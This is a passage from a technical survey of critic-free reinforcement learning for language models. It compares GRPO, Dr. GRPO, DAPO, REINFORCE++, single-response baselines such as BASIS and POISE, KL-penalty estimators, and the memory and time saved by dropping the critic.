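Advantages stay bounded even when all the rewards in a group are nearly the same, because the largest difference from the mean shrinks along with the standard deviation it is divided by.

Let z₁ be one standardised reward in a group of G. All G of them add up to 0, and their squares add up to G. The other G−1 values must therefore add up to −z₁. The squares of G−1 numbers with a fixed total have the smallest sum when the numbers are equal, so here they add up to at least z₁²/(G−1). This gives

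z₁² + z₁²/(G−1) ≤ G, and therefore |z₁| ≤ √(G−1)

The limit on the size of an advantage is 1.73 for a group of four responses, 2.65 for eight and 7.94 for 64. A response reaches it when all the others share a different reward. For example, if only one response out of 64 is correct, it gets an advantage of 7.94 and each wrong one gets −0.13.

The problem is that GRPO turns tiny differences in reward into large differences in advantage. If the reward model had given the four responses 1.002, 1.001, 1.0005 and 1.0005, their advantages would still be 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. In the original example, A scores 1.5 higher than C, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts that people would prefer A to C about 82% of the time. With a gap of 0.0015, it predicts 50.04%. GRPO makes the same update in both cases, even though the smaller differences probably reflect the reward model's quirks more than the quality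 of the responses.

Pass-or-fail rewards largely avoid this problem because any difference between them is at least one point. For learned rewards, Rane and colleagues set a minimum for the standard deviation. With a minimum of 0.1, the advantages in the second case would shrink to 0.01, 0, −0.005 and −0.005. RLOO doesn't need this minimum because its advantages are always proportional to the differences between rewards.

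### Dividing by the response length

GRPO averages over the tokens of each response before it averages over responses. If two wrong responses both have an advantage of −1, each token's weight is 1/100 in a 100-token response but 1/1,000 in a 1,000-token one. Liu and colleagues argue that this pushes the policy towards long answers when it is wrong and short ones when it is right. When most responses are wrong, responses could become longer overall.

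Liu and colleagues suggest that GRPO's division by response length may partly explain why DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer during training. DeepSeek trained this reasoning model with GRPO directly from a pretrained model, and many researchers took the longer responses as a sign that it was learning to reason more carefully. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) also reports a length bias in GRPO and finds that training on incorrect responses contributes significantly to it.

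Liu and colleagues' alternative, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), removes the divisions by the group's standard deviation and by each response's length. The advantage is the reward minus the group mean, and the sum over tokens is divided by a constant, such as the maximum response length. These advantages equal RLOO's apart from a factor of G/(G−1), and Dr. GRPO uses them in PPO's clipped objective.

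One experiment compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, using MATH questions and pass-or-fail rewards. Responses grew longer under both methods at first, but under GRPO they kept growing after the reward had begun to level off. Dr. GRPO largely prevented this, and its wrong answers on five benchmarks were much shorter, with no loss of accuracy. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model showed a similar difference in length. GRPO's division by response length is the most likely cause, but the comparison does not prove it, because Dr. GRPO also removes the division by the standard deviation of the rewards.

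The problem also occurs in implementations of PPO, which uses a critic. Liu and colleagues checked five open-source ones and found that all of them divided the loss by response length, even though PPO's formula does not. Some of this code was older than GRPO. Longer responses in PPO runs may therefore have the same cause.

Another solution comes from DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO that divides by the total number of tokens in all the responses. *λ-GRPO* (2025) compares these rules and proposes learning the token weights instead. The table shows the weights for a group with one response of 100 tokens and another of 300, if Dr. GRPO uses a maximum length of 1,000:

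| Method | Weight per token, short response | Weight per token, long response | Total weight, short to long |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1/200 | 1/600 | 1 to 1 |
| DAPO | 1/400 | 1/400 | 1 to 3 |
| Dr. GRPO | 1/2,000 | 1/2,000 | 1 to 3 |

Within this group, DAPO and Dr. GRPO differ only in scale, which the learning rate can offset. But DAPO's divisor depends on the length of the sampled responses, so a token counts for less when those responses are long. Dr. GRPO divides by a constant, and only a constant divisor preserves the policy gradient exactly.

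### The KL penalty in the loss

GRPO adds the KL penalty to the loss and differentiates it directly, whereas PPO subtracts it from the reward at each token. Shao and colleagues made this change to keep the advantage calculation simple. It also prevents standardisation from magnifying small differences in the penalty. If the penalty were part of the reward and all the responses to a prompt were correct, their rewards would differ only because of the penalty. Dividing by the standard deviation would then scale those differences to a standard deviation of 1, however small the penalty's coefficient β was.

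GRPO has to estimate the KL divergence from the sampled tokens. Let u be the probability of a token under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists three common estimators:

- k₁ = −log u
- k₂ = ½ (log u)²
- k₃ = u − 1 − log u

Both k₁ and k₃ equal the KL divergence on average, whereas the average of k₂ differs from it slightly. GRPO uses k₃, which is never negative and usually varies less than k₁.

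However, training uses the estimator's gradient, which can be wrong even if the estimator is right on average. A change in the policy alters both the estimate for each token and the probability of sampling that token. Differentiating the loss captures only the change in the estimate. For a single token position, the correct gradient is the average of log(π/π_ref) · ∇ log π. The table shows the multiplier on ∇ log π when each estimator is used in the loss. A positive multiplier makes the token less likely, and a negative one makes it more likely.

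| Estimator | Multiplier | Token twice as likely under the policy | Token 50 times less likely under the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| k₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| k₂ | log(π/π_ref) | 0.69 | −3.9 |
| k₃ | 1 − π_ref/π | 0.5 | −49 |

With k₁, the multiplier is always 1, so the gradient averages to zero and the penalty adds noise without holding the policy back. With k₂, the gradient is correct for that position. With k₃, the gradient is nearly correct while the policy stays close to the reference model, but it can become very large for tokens that the policy has made very unlikely. The technical report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes the resulting updates as noisy and a cause of unstable training.

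DeepSeek's correction multiplies k₃ by the probability ratio ρ. The gradient then includes the missing part, and the multiplier becomes ρ · log(π/π_ref), which is ρ times the multiplier for k₂. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) gets a similar result by reporting the value of k₃ but using the gradient of k₂.

These corrections treat each token separately and ignore its effect on the penalties for later tokens. For the KL divergence of a whole response, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, show that k₁ in the reward gives an unbiased gradient, while k₁ in the loss and k₃ in either place do not. They tested all four options by training two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on MATH. To isolate the penalty, they used RLOO with five responses per prompt:

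| Estimator | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
| k₁ | Stable, best results | Unstable in several runs |
| k₃ | Partial or complete collapse | Stable, lower results |

At β = 0.05, putting k₁ in the reward gave better results on both models than GRPO's method of putting k₃ in the loss. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average relative gain was 6% on mathematics benchmarks and 19% on college science questions. For the Llama model, the gains were 16% and 4%. Some of the improvement may come from restraining the policy less, since lower values of β gave better results with both options and the same β may restrain the policy more with one than the other. Shah and colleagues did not test k₂.

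Liu and colleagues omit the KL penalty when a program checks the answers, because the policy then has no learned reward model to exploit. Omitting it also frees the memory that the reference model would occupy. DeepSeek found that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics. Neither result justifies dropping the penalty when the reward comes from a learned model.

### Use by model developers

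After DeepSeekMath, DeepSeek used GRPO to train its general-purpose model DeepSeek-V3. Verifiable rewards covered mathematics and code, while a reward model scored responses that needed judgment, such as creative writing. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 made GRPO widely known in 2025. Zhou and colleagues put R1's post-training at about 147,000 hours on Nvidia H800 chips, and they mention Qwen2.5 among the open models that later used GRPO.

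DeepSeek still used GRPO for DeepSeek-V3.2 in December 2025, in a single stage that covered reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences. The model's post-training used more than 10% as much compute as its pretraining. This version of GRPO computes the advantage as the reward minus the group mean. It no longer divides by the standard deviation, the step that most clearly distinguished GRPO's advantages from RLOO's, but the objective still divides by response length. Training also ignores a response with a negative advantage if the policy has moved too far from the one that generated it.

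Other developers have mainly changed the objective:

- **DAPO** raises the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 so that unlikely tokens can gain probability faster, weights all tokens equally, and filters out prompts whose responses all earn the same reward.
- **GSPO**, from Alibaba's Qwen team, uses one probability ratio for the whole response instead of one per token.
- **CISPO**, which the Chinese company MiniMax introduced with its M1 model in 2025, caps the probability ratio but lets every token keep contributing to the gradient.
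- **GMPO** replaces the separate token ratios with their geometric mean, so that a single extreme ratio has less effect.

GSPO is mainly useful for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few parts of the network. A small update can change which parts a token uses, which can abruptly change its probability. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) credits GSPO with preventing the collapses that token-level ratios cause in these models.

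Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization*, report that a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 63.4% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks when trained with GMPO, compared with 59.3% when trained with GRPO. They still clip each token separately, because clipping a whole response can discard useful updates from all its tokens.

All four variants keep the group's mean reward as the baseline, so they still need several responses to every prompt.

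## Baselines that need only one response per prompt

For a fixed number of responses per training step, larger groups mean fewer prompts. Choi and colleagues prove that if the baseline comes from outside the group, the gradient estimate has the lowest variance when each prompt gets one response.

A perfect baseline would remove the last term of the error formula for RLOO. For GSM8K, the error of a 512-response step would then fall by about 10%, from 351 with groups of 16 to 317 with single responses. For converting numbers between bases, where the best group size was about 4, the reduction would be more than a third. These are upper limits on the gain, since no practical method predicts the expected reward perfectly.

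Choi and colleagues also measured the effect on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model. They compared one response per prompt with eight, keeping the total number of responses and the quality of the baselines the same. Using eight responses per prompt gave a higher gradient variance, and the gap was larger when the prompts came from several domains than when they were all mathematics questions.

Groups also cause delays because GRPO cannot compute an advantage until the slowest response in the group is finished, which can take a long time if the policy searches the web or runs code. Some feedback exists for only one response, such as when a user marks a chatbot's answer as unhelpful without seeing or rating any others.

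### REINFORCE++

Hu (2024) introduced REINFORCE++ in a blog post as REINFORCE with several of PPO's techniques added. In the version for one response per prompt, each token first gets the score of the whole response minus the KL penalties from that token onwards:

Aₜ = r(x,y) − β · ( sum of log[ π_old(yᵢ|sᵢ) / π_ref(yᵢ|sᵢ) ] over all i ≥ t )

The algorithm then subtracts the mean of these values over the whole batch and divides by their standard deviation. The policy trains on these normalized values with PPO's clipped objective. Hu and colleagues note that this is closely related to PPO with λ = 1, where a critic's prediction replaces the batch mean.

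Suppose the four responses from the running example belong to a batch with a mean reward of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 2.0, and ignore the KL penalty. Response A, with a reward of 2.0, gets an advantage of (2.0 − 0.2)/2.0 = 0.9. B gets 0.4, and C and D get 0.15 each. Like the moving-average baseline, the batch mean does not adjust for how easy a prompt is, so even the worst responses here, C and D, become more likely.

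These errors cancel over many samples, because the batch mean hardly depends on any single response. In a batch of 1,024 responses, including a response's own reward in the mean shrinks the expected gradient by only 0.1%. However, the batch mean leaves more noise than a baseline computed for each prompt. In the example, the average squared advantage before the division is 1.02 with the batch mean, compared with 1.38 without a baseline, 0.63 with the greedy reward and 0.38 with the prompt's own expected reward.

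Dividing by the batch's standard deviation is less of a problem because every response in the batch has the same divisor. The division therefore acts like a change in the learning rate and does not reweight prompts as GRPO's does. Hu and colleagues prove that GRPO's advantage differs on average from the true one, but by their criterion, dividing by any constant other than 1 would also count as bias. Their more useful point is that the standard deviation of a large batch is nearly constant, while that of a small group depends heavily on the response being judged.

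Hu and colleagues recommend rewards of −1 and 1 over 0 and 1 for this version. Without a KL penalty, the choice should make no difference, since centring and scaling turn both pairs into the same advantages. With a penalty, rewards of −1 and 1 double the difference in reward between right and wrong answers, which has the same effect as halving β.

### Subtracting the group mean first

A second version, REINFORCE++ with baseline, fixes the problem with easy and hard prompts by going back to sampling a group of responses for each prompt. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, then divides by the standard deviation of these centred rewards across the batch. In the example, the centred rewards are 1.0, 0, −0.5 and −0.5. If the standard deviation across the batch is 0.5, the advantages are 2, 0, −1 and −1.

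These are RLOO's advantages multiplied by a constant that is the same for the whole batch. When a group's scores are nearly equal, its advantages therefore stay small, whereas GRPO would magnify them. This version also moves the KL penalty from the reward to the loss, using the k₂ estimator. But it needs several responses per prompt, and the original version was attractive because it needed only one.

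### What the REINFORCE++ experiments tested

Only one of the experiments by Hu and colleagues trained with single responses. They started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, used a reward model trained on about 700,000 preference pairs, and tested the results on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult chat requests:

| Method | Responses per prompt | Score | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
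| GRPO | 4 | 46.8 | 860 |
| REINFORCE++ | 1 | 46.7 | 832 |
| ReMax | 1 sampled, 1 greedy | 45.1 | 805 |
| RLOO | 4 | 44.6 | 866 |

REINFORCE++ matched GRPO's benchmark scores, although the baseline in REINFORCE++ does not depend on the prompt. During training, GRPO's reward rose faster, but so did its KL divergence from the reference model. Hu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that GRPO was exploiting the reward model. The equal scores do little to support that interpretation, since exploitation should have made GRPO's answers worse.

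The other experiments sampled a group of responses per prompt, so they compare ways of scaling advantages and provide little evidence about using single responses. In the most dramatic one, the policy was trained on only the 30 problems of AIME-24, a competition for American high-school students, and tested on the 2025 edition. GRPO reached 95.0% on the training problems, but its pass@16 on the new ones, meaning how often at least one of 16 tries was correct, was only 0.4%. REINFORCE++ reached 71.0% on the training problems and 40.0% on the new ones.

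The 40.0% figure is questionable. It corresponds to 12 of the 30 problems, while the reported accuracy for a single try was 2.5%. If both figures come from the same 16 tries per problem, there were 12 correct answers in 480 tries, so the policy must have solved each of the 12 problems exactly once. A model would normally solve some of them several times. Even if the figures are right, 30 problems are too few to show how the methods differ in ordinary training.

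The remaining results mostly favour REINFORCE++, by smaller margins. On logic puzzles about who is lying, it averaged 62.1 against GRPO's 55.7, and its lead came from puzzles with four or more characters. After training on MATH, it scored higher than GRPO on AIME-24 (21.0% against 19.0%) but lower on held-out MATH problems (72.0% against 73.0%).

In a test of tool use, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model learned to solve mathematics problems with Python. The version with a group baseline averaged 24.10% on five competitions, compared with 22.58% for GRPO and 21.85% for PPO. Most of its lead over GRPO comes from AIME 2025; on the other four competitions, it averaged 23.3% and GRPO averaged 22.8%. The two methods also use different KL estimators, so the scaling of advantages may not explain the whole gap. Hu and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars for any of these comparisons,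 so differences of one or two points cannot be distinguished from chance.

### A larger test of batch-wide scaling

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of handling advantages on an 8-billion-parameter model with verifiable mathematics rewards. They divided the advantages by the group's standard deviation, divided them by the batch's standard deviation, or left them unscaled. The three methods performed similarly. Khatri and colleagues chose the batch's standard deviation for their training recipe, ScaleRL, because they considered it theoretically sound and "marginally better".

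They then changed one part of the finished recipe at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours each, and fitted a curve to estimate the success rate at which each run would level off. Going back to dividing by the group's standard deviation changed this level by no more than the margin of error of 0.02, which they had estimated from three repeated runs. ScaleRL therefore shows mainly that the choice of divisor matters little, although Hu and colleagues cite it as confirmation of their approach.

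It also does not test the single-response version, because all three methods subtracted the mean of a group of 16. Khatri and colleagues varied the group size between 8 and 32 with the total number of responses fixed, and the estimated final success rates ranged only from 0.585 to 0.610. That fits the flat error curve calculated for RLOO.

### A running record for each prompt

A prompt usually comes up several times during training, so its earlier rewards can supply the baseline. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (Xu and Ding, 2025) counts the successes and failures for each prompt and uses the share of successes as the baseline. The algorithm updates the counts only after computing the advantage, so the new response cannot influence its own baseline.

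Old results become less relevant as the policy improves, so the method multiplies both counts by a factor between 0.875 and 0.96 before adding a new result. The more the policy has changed since it last answered the prompt, the smaller the factor. This gives the record an effective memory of 8 to 25 responses.

Suppose the record for a prompt holds 6 successes and 2 failures, so the baseline is 0.75. If the next response is wrong, its advantage is −0.75. Discounting the old counts by a factor of 0.875 shrinks them to 5.25 and 1.75, and the new failure raises the failure count to 2.75. The baseline for the next visit is 5.25/8, or about 0.66. For scores from a learned reward model, a moving average of past scores replaces the two counts.

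After subtracting the baseline, the method centres and scales the advantages over the batch, as REINFORCE++ does. It also samples prompts according to their estimated success rates, choosing a prompt with a rate of 50% 11 times as often as one that the policy always or never solves. This shifts the objective towards prompts of medium difficulty, whereas GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives extra weight to very easy and very hard prompts.

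The method is still critic-free, because its table of counts needs no training and takes almost no memory. The main extra work is generating eight responses per prompt before training to create the starting record. For 17,000 prompts, that is 136,000 responses, about as many as 66 training steps generate at Xu and Ding's batch size. Other runs that start from the same model can reuse these responses.

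Xu and Ding trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to solve mathematics problems using Python, once with their method and once with GRPO. Each training step used 2,048 responses. Their method used one response to each of 2,048 prompts, while GRPO used eight responses to each of 256 prompts. They then sampled 32 answers to each problem from five competitions. The most common answer was correct for 63.8% of the problems with their method and 60.4% with GRPO. The average accuracy of a single answer was almost the same, 56.0% with their method and 55.7% with GRPO.

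Over 60% of GRPO's responses, and later more than 80%, came from groups whose rewards were all equal, so they contributed nothing to the updates. Surprisingly, avoiding this waste did not improve average accuracy more. The two methods also differ in how they choose prompts, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the baseline.

A smaller ablation is more informative about the baseline itself. When Xu and Ding removed the record and kept only batch centring and scaling, which is close to single-response REINFORCE++, accuracy on AIME 2025 fell sharply. Starting without the eight initial responses made early training unstable and lowered the final result.

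Xu and Ding also simulated the time it takes to collect 24 responses when a few are very slow. Running six groups of eight and keeping the first three groups to finish took 486 seconds. Starting 48 independent responses and keeping the first 24 took 112 seconds, less than a quarter of the time. But keeping only the fastest responses means that the policy rarely trains on slow ones, even if they are better. A system that waited for every response would have to save time another way, such as by starting new prompts while the slow responses finish.

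The record works best when prompts recur often. If a run uses each prompt only once, as is common with large collections of chat requests, the baseline would reflect only the initial responses from the untrained policy.

### Sharing information across the batch

Gong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, estimate how each prompt's success rate will change during training and use the rest of the batch to correct the estimate. Before training, the starting policy writes 32 or 64 responses to every prompt. Their success rate p gives a forecast

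V = p·exp(1/β) / ( 1 − p + p·exp(1/β) )

The forecast is the success rate of the best policy under a KL penalty with coefficient β, which follows from the formula that multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/β). The runs have no KL penalty, so β only represents how far training has progressed. As β decreases, the forecast rises from near the initial success rate p toward 1. At each step, BASIS tries 230 values of β and picks the one whose baselines best fit the rewards in the current batch. In the experiments β settled at about 0.4, which gives a forecast of 58% for a prompt with an initial success rate of 10%.

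BASIS then multiplies each forecast by a correction factor based on the other prompts in the batch:

( sum of rⱼ/(1−Vⱼ) ) / ( sum of Vⱼ/(1−Vⱼ) )

If three other prompts each have a forecast of 0.5 and the policy solves two of them, the factor is 4/3, so a forecast of 0.3 becomes a baseline of 0.4. Easy prompts affect the factor most, because a prompt with a forecast of 0.9 has 81 times the weight of one with a forecast of 0.1. This weighting minimises the error if the forecasts are all wrong by the same proportion, but it would work less well if easy and hard prompts improved at different rates.

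A response's own reward does not enter its correction factor, but it slightly affects the choice of β, which introduces bias. Gong and colleagues suggest choosing β from the previous batch to avoid this. Prompts that the starting policy always or never solved get a baseline of zero. For prompts it always solved, zero is far from the expected reward, but this may do little harm, because in the earlier example with a 90% success rate, a baseline of zero gave lower variance than the exact expected reward did.

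On a partly trained 7-billion-parameter model, the BASIS baseline had a mean squared error 69% lower than the batch mean's, and also lower than that of the average of eight new responses to the same prompt. However, the comparison leaves out the initial responses that BASIS depends on. Using 64 initial responses instead of eight reduced its error by more than half.

Gong and colleagues then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with three objectives: GRPO's, GSPO's, and GPG, which does without probability ratios. Every run used 512 responses per step. The table shows average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks, after 150 steps for BASIS and 300 for the others:

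| Objective | Group of 8 | One response, no baseline | One response, batch mean | One response, BASIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 47.1% | 19.2% | 43.1% | 47.3% |
| GPG | 49.2% | 22.7% | 46.3% | 48.3% |
| GSPO | 50.2% | 45.8% | 49.5% | 48.1% |

Training without a baseline collapsed under GRPO and GPG. Using the batch mean as the baseline prevented the collapse and came within 1 to 4 points of the groups of eight, which is useful outside evidence for single-response REINFORCE++. BASIS improved on the batch mean under two of the objectives but not under GSPO, where even training without a baseline worked fairly well.

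With GRPO's objective, BASIS took 8.3 hours to train for 150 steps, while groups of eight took 15.5 hours to train for 300. BASIS finished sooner because it stopped after half as many steps. Over 300 steps, it took 16.6 hours, slightly longer than the group method. Without the group method's accuracy at 150 steps, it is unclear how much faster BASIS learned.

The reported times also exclude the time spent generating the initial responses. The starting policy generated 64 responses for each of 17,398 prompts, about 1.1 million in total and more than 14 times as many as the 150 training steps used. Gong and colleagues say this took a few hours on the same machine and that they reused the results across experiments. For a single run, those hours could offset much of the time saved.

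BASIS is critic-free because it looks up forecasts in a table instead of training a value network. It also extends to learned reward models, where the initial responses must be used to estimate the variance of each prompt's scores as well as their mean. In a test on the helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, BASIS earned higher training rewards than REINFORCE and REINFORCE++ late in the run.

### Reading a value from the policy's internal states

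The linear model of Choi and colleagues, part of the POISE method, needs no responses collected in advance. Its inputs are the policy's average uncertainty about its next token and the policy's activations at one layer, averaged separately over the last tokens of the prompt and the last tokens of the reasoning.

For each of a prompt's two responses, a regression model predicts the reward from the other response's activations, and this prediction is the baseline. Each training target is a noisy 0 or 1, but the model learns from many prompts at once and keeps a store of recent examples. It updates only after computing the baselines for the current batch. The policy already computes the activations while processing the responses, so the method adds little computation.

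POISE therefore doesn't quite belong among the single-response methods, but Choi and colleagues also tested versions that do. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems and averaged its accuracy over seven benchmarks:

| Method | Responses per prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| POISE | 2 | 50.1% |
| PPO with a full-size critic | 1 | 49.3% |
| POISE, using only the prompt's activations | 1 | 47.5% |
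| POISE, using the same response's activations | 1 | 40.7% |

Using a response's own activations for its baseline lowered performance by more than 9 points, which suggests that the bias is serious in practice. A baseline computed from the prompt alone is valid and allows twice as many prompts per batch, but performance was still 2.6 points below the full method's. The extra information in the reasoning seems to have helped more than the extra prompts did.

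In a larger experiment with six kinds of tasks, including code, science and logic, POISE averaged 58.1% on 17 benchmarks. DAPO with eight responses per prompt averaged 56.8%, and RLOO with two averaged 56.4%. On a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model, POISE averaged 49.9%, DAPO 48.0% and RLOO 48.3%. RLOO is the cleaner comparison because it uses the same number of prompts and responses as POISE, so POISE's lead over RLOO of about 1.6 points on both models probably comes from its better baseline.

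Whether POISE is critic-free depends on the definition. It has no second large network, so it keeps the memory savings of critic-free methods. But it trains a predictor of expected reward by regression, as a critic does, and the predictor resembles the value head that some PPO implementations attach to the policy. Unlike a PPO value head, the predictor gives one value for the whole response, and training it does not change the policy's weights. The predictor is best described as a very small critic. *Hista and Numca* (2026) is closer to a full critic because it uses internal states to estimate values partway through a response, so different tokens can have different baselines.

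Choi and colleagues tested POISE only with pass-or-fail rewards. They leave open whether a linear model could predict the finer-grained, noisier scores that a learned judge gives to open-ended answers.

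## Memory and compute saved by removing the critic

A critic as large as the policy nearly doubles the memory that RLHF needs, because a model in training takes up about eight times as much memory as a frozen one. With the Adam optimiser and mixed precision, in which most of the computation uses 2-byte numbers, each parameter of a trained model needs about 16 bytes:

- 2 bytes for the weight and 2 for its gradient
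- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the weight
- 8 bytes for two running averages that Adam keeps, one of the gradient and one of its square

A frozen model needs only 2 bytes per parameter, for the weight. At 7 billion parameters, a trained model takes 112 GB and a frozen one takes 14 GB. PPO uses two trained models and two frozen ones, for a total of 252 GB. Removing the critic reduces the total by 44%, to 140 GB. These totals exclude activations, the intermediate results stored for computing gradients, because their size depends on the batch and the response length.

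A run with verifiable rewards needs no reward model, and a run without a KL penalty needs no reference model. The critic then makes up a larger share of the total:

| Frozen models in use | PPO | Without the critic | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model and reference model | 252 GB | 140 GB | 44% |
| One of the two | 238 GB | 126 GB | 47% |
| Neither | 224 GB | 112 GB | 50% |

Verma likewise puts the saving at close to half of a run's memory, which holds only if the critic is as large as the policy. InstructGPT's largest policy had 175 billion parameters and its critic had 6 billion, so by the same arithmetic the critic accounted for about 3% of the memory.

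Li and colleagues advertise a saving of 46% for ReMax on Llama-2-7B. They calculated this figure from the sizes of the components and did not measure it. Their calculation includes 45.6 GB of activations for each trained model, for eight sequences of 512 tokens. The components add up to about 317 GB for PPO and 171 GB for ReMax. (The paper prints 319 and 172 GB because of a small slip in addition, which does not affect the percentage.)

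The calculation assumes that the policy's and the critic's activations are in memory at the same time. If the code updates the two models one after the other, the second can reuse the first's activation memory, and the saving falls to 37%. Li and colleagues also report that training the much smaller GPT-2 used about 37 GB with PPO and 15 GB with ReMax. Removing one of two equally large trained models can't account for all of this 60% saving, so other differences between the two programs must have contributed.

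### Making the critic cheaper without removing it

Offloading moves data from the GPU to main memory. The precise weights and Adam's running averages are usually offloaded because training needs them only once per step. They take up 12 of the 16 bytes per parameter, so offloading them reduces each trained model to 28 GB on the GPU but makes the update slower.

Sharding splits a model's data among several GPUs. A common version, ZeRO-2, splits the gradients and optimiser data but keeps a full copy of the weights on every GPU, while ZeRO-3 splits the weights as well. With ZeRO-3, the critic still takes up 112 GB in total, but this comes to 14 GB per GPU across eight GPUs and less than 2 GB per GPU across 64.

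*Unlocking the Critic* measures the memory saved by freezing a 4-billion-parameter critic, which stays in memory but no longer trains. Freezing it should save 14 bytes per parameter, or 7 GB on each of eight GPUs. The measured saving is 9.4 GB per GPU, and activations probably account for the difference.

Adapters reduce the number of trained parameters. LoRA, the best-known kind, freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. If the adapters have 1% as many parameters as the model, the gradients and optimiser data need very little memory, and a critic needs about 15 GB instead of 112 GB. The models can also share one frozen set of weights and differ only in their adapters. A critic then adds only about 1 GB. The reference model is the shared model with the policy's adapter switched off.

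A value head goes furthest, since it adds almost nothing to the policy's memory. Its drawback is that training the critic also changes the weights that the policy uses to write. The table applies these options to a 7-billion-parameter model, again without activations:

| Arrangement | PPO | Without the critic | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate models | 252 GB | 140 GB | 44% |
| Optimiser data offloaded | 84 GB | 56 GB | 33% |
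| Adapters on separate copies | 58 GB | 43 GB | 26% |
| Adapters on one shared copy | 16 GB | 15 GB | 7% |
| Critic as a value head | 140 GB | 140 GB | 0% |

Removing the critic saves the most memory when the critic is a separate model and all the weights are trained. It saves little when the policy and critic share a model that is fine-tuned with adapters.

Memory comparisons between real runs can mislead if the runs are set up differently. In the experiments by Rane and colleagues, GRPO used about 4 GB of GPU memory and PPO used 5.5 to 6 GB. But the GRPO runs offloaded the reward model and limited responses to 64 tokens, half the limit for PPO, and they warn against treating the gap as an advantage of GRPO itself. Their GRPO run was also the slowest, partly because it repeatedly moved the reward model between the GPU and main memory.

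### ReMax and PPO on the same GPUs

Li and colleagues timed both methods on Llama-2-7B, using A800 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. One epoch, or full pass through the data, covered 33,000 samples of 512 tokens. For each setting they used the largest batch that fitted:

| GPUs | Optimiser data | Method | Largest batch | Generation per step | Training per step | One epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
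| 4 | On the GPUs | PPO | Out of memory | – | – | – |
| 4 | On the GPUs | ReMax | 96 | 9.2 s | 4.0 s | 1.8 h |
| 4 | Offloaded | PPO | 112 | 4.7 s | 24.6 s | 2.9 h |
| 4 | Offloaded | ReMax | 152 | 10.4 s | 14.0 s | 2.0 h |
| 1 | Offloaded | PPO | 30 | 5.2 s | 30.4 s | 12.8 h |
| 1 | Offloaded | ReMax | 38 | 11.0 s | 16.7 s | 9.1 h |

PPO failed on four GPUs because its two trained models, the policy and the critic, left almost no memory for activations. Li and colleagues used ZeRO-2 for the trained models and offloaded the frozen ones. Each GPU therefore held 14 GB of weights per trained model, plus a quarter of that model's 98 GB of gradients and optimizer states, for a total of 38.5 GB. The two models together took up 77 of the 80 GB on each GPU, while ReMax trains only the policy.

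The advertised speed-up of 1.6 compares ReMax without offloading (1.8 hours) to PPO with offloading (2.9 hours), so it combines the effect of the algorithm with that of offloading. When both methods use offloading, the speed-up is 2.9/2.0, or 1.45, and on a single GPU it is 1.41. The 1.6 figure is still a fair comparison for someone who has these four GPUs, since PPO has no faster option on them.

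Part of the remaining gain comes from larger batches. With offloading on four GPUs, generation and training took 24.4 seconds per step for ReMax and 29.3 seconds for PPO, or 1.2 times as long, but each ReMax step covered 36% more prompts. Both methods also spent about half an hour per epoch on other work, such as scoring responses, which reduces the relative difference in total time.

The speed-up also depends on how well PPO runs. Li and colleagues' code repository lists older timings for 45,000 samples on A100 GPUs. With offloading on four GPUs, PPO took 6.0 hours and ReMax 2.8, a ratio of 2.1. In the paper's timings, ReMax's time per sample was almost the same as in the older set, but PPO's was a third lower.

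Cutting off the greedy response at 128 tokens further reduced the time for an epoch of ReMax, from 2.0 to 1.6 hours with offloading and from 1.8 to 1.4 hours without it. Li and colleagues describe this version as 2.1 times as fast as PPO, but it is 1.8 times as fast when both methods use offloading.

### The time for one step

Let g be the time to generate one response to every prompt in a batch, and b the time to train one model on those responses. Leaving out the frozen models, which only need a quick pass over the finished text, Li and colleagues estimate the time per step as

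PPO: g + 2b

ReMax: 2g + b

ReMax generates two responses per prompt instead of PPO's one, but it trains only one model instead of two. It is therefore faster than PPO only if generating a response takes less time (g) than training a model on it (b).

That condition clearly held with offloading, where PPO's times on four GPUs give a g of 4.7 seconds and a b of 12.3 seconds. Without offloading, ReMax's times give a g of 4.6 seconds and a b of 4.0 seconds. If PPO had fit in memory at the same batch size, its step would have taken 4.6 + 8.0 = 12.6 seconds, slightly less than ReMax's 13.2. So ReMax was faster mainly because it avoided offloading or made better use of the limited memory. On GPUs with more memory, it could have lost its speed advantage.

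Whether group methods cost more than PPO depends on whether the comparison holds the number of prompts or the number of responses fixed:

| Method | Time per prompt | Time per response used for training |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, one response | g + 2b | g + 2b |
| PPO, G responses | G(g + 2b) | g + 2b |
| ReMax | 2g + b | 2g + b |
| RLOO or GRPO, G responses | G(g + b) | g + b |
| REINFORCE++, one response | g + b | g + b |

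Even a group of two takes longer per prompt than PPO with one response, because 2g + 2b is always more than g + 2b. But group methods always take less time per response than PPO because they skip the critic's training pass. Comparisons with a fixed number of responses per step are now common, and PPO can use groups too. For example, the PPO runs in *Unlocking the Critic* sampled eight responses to each of 128 prompts.

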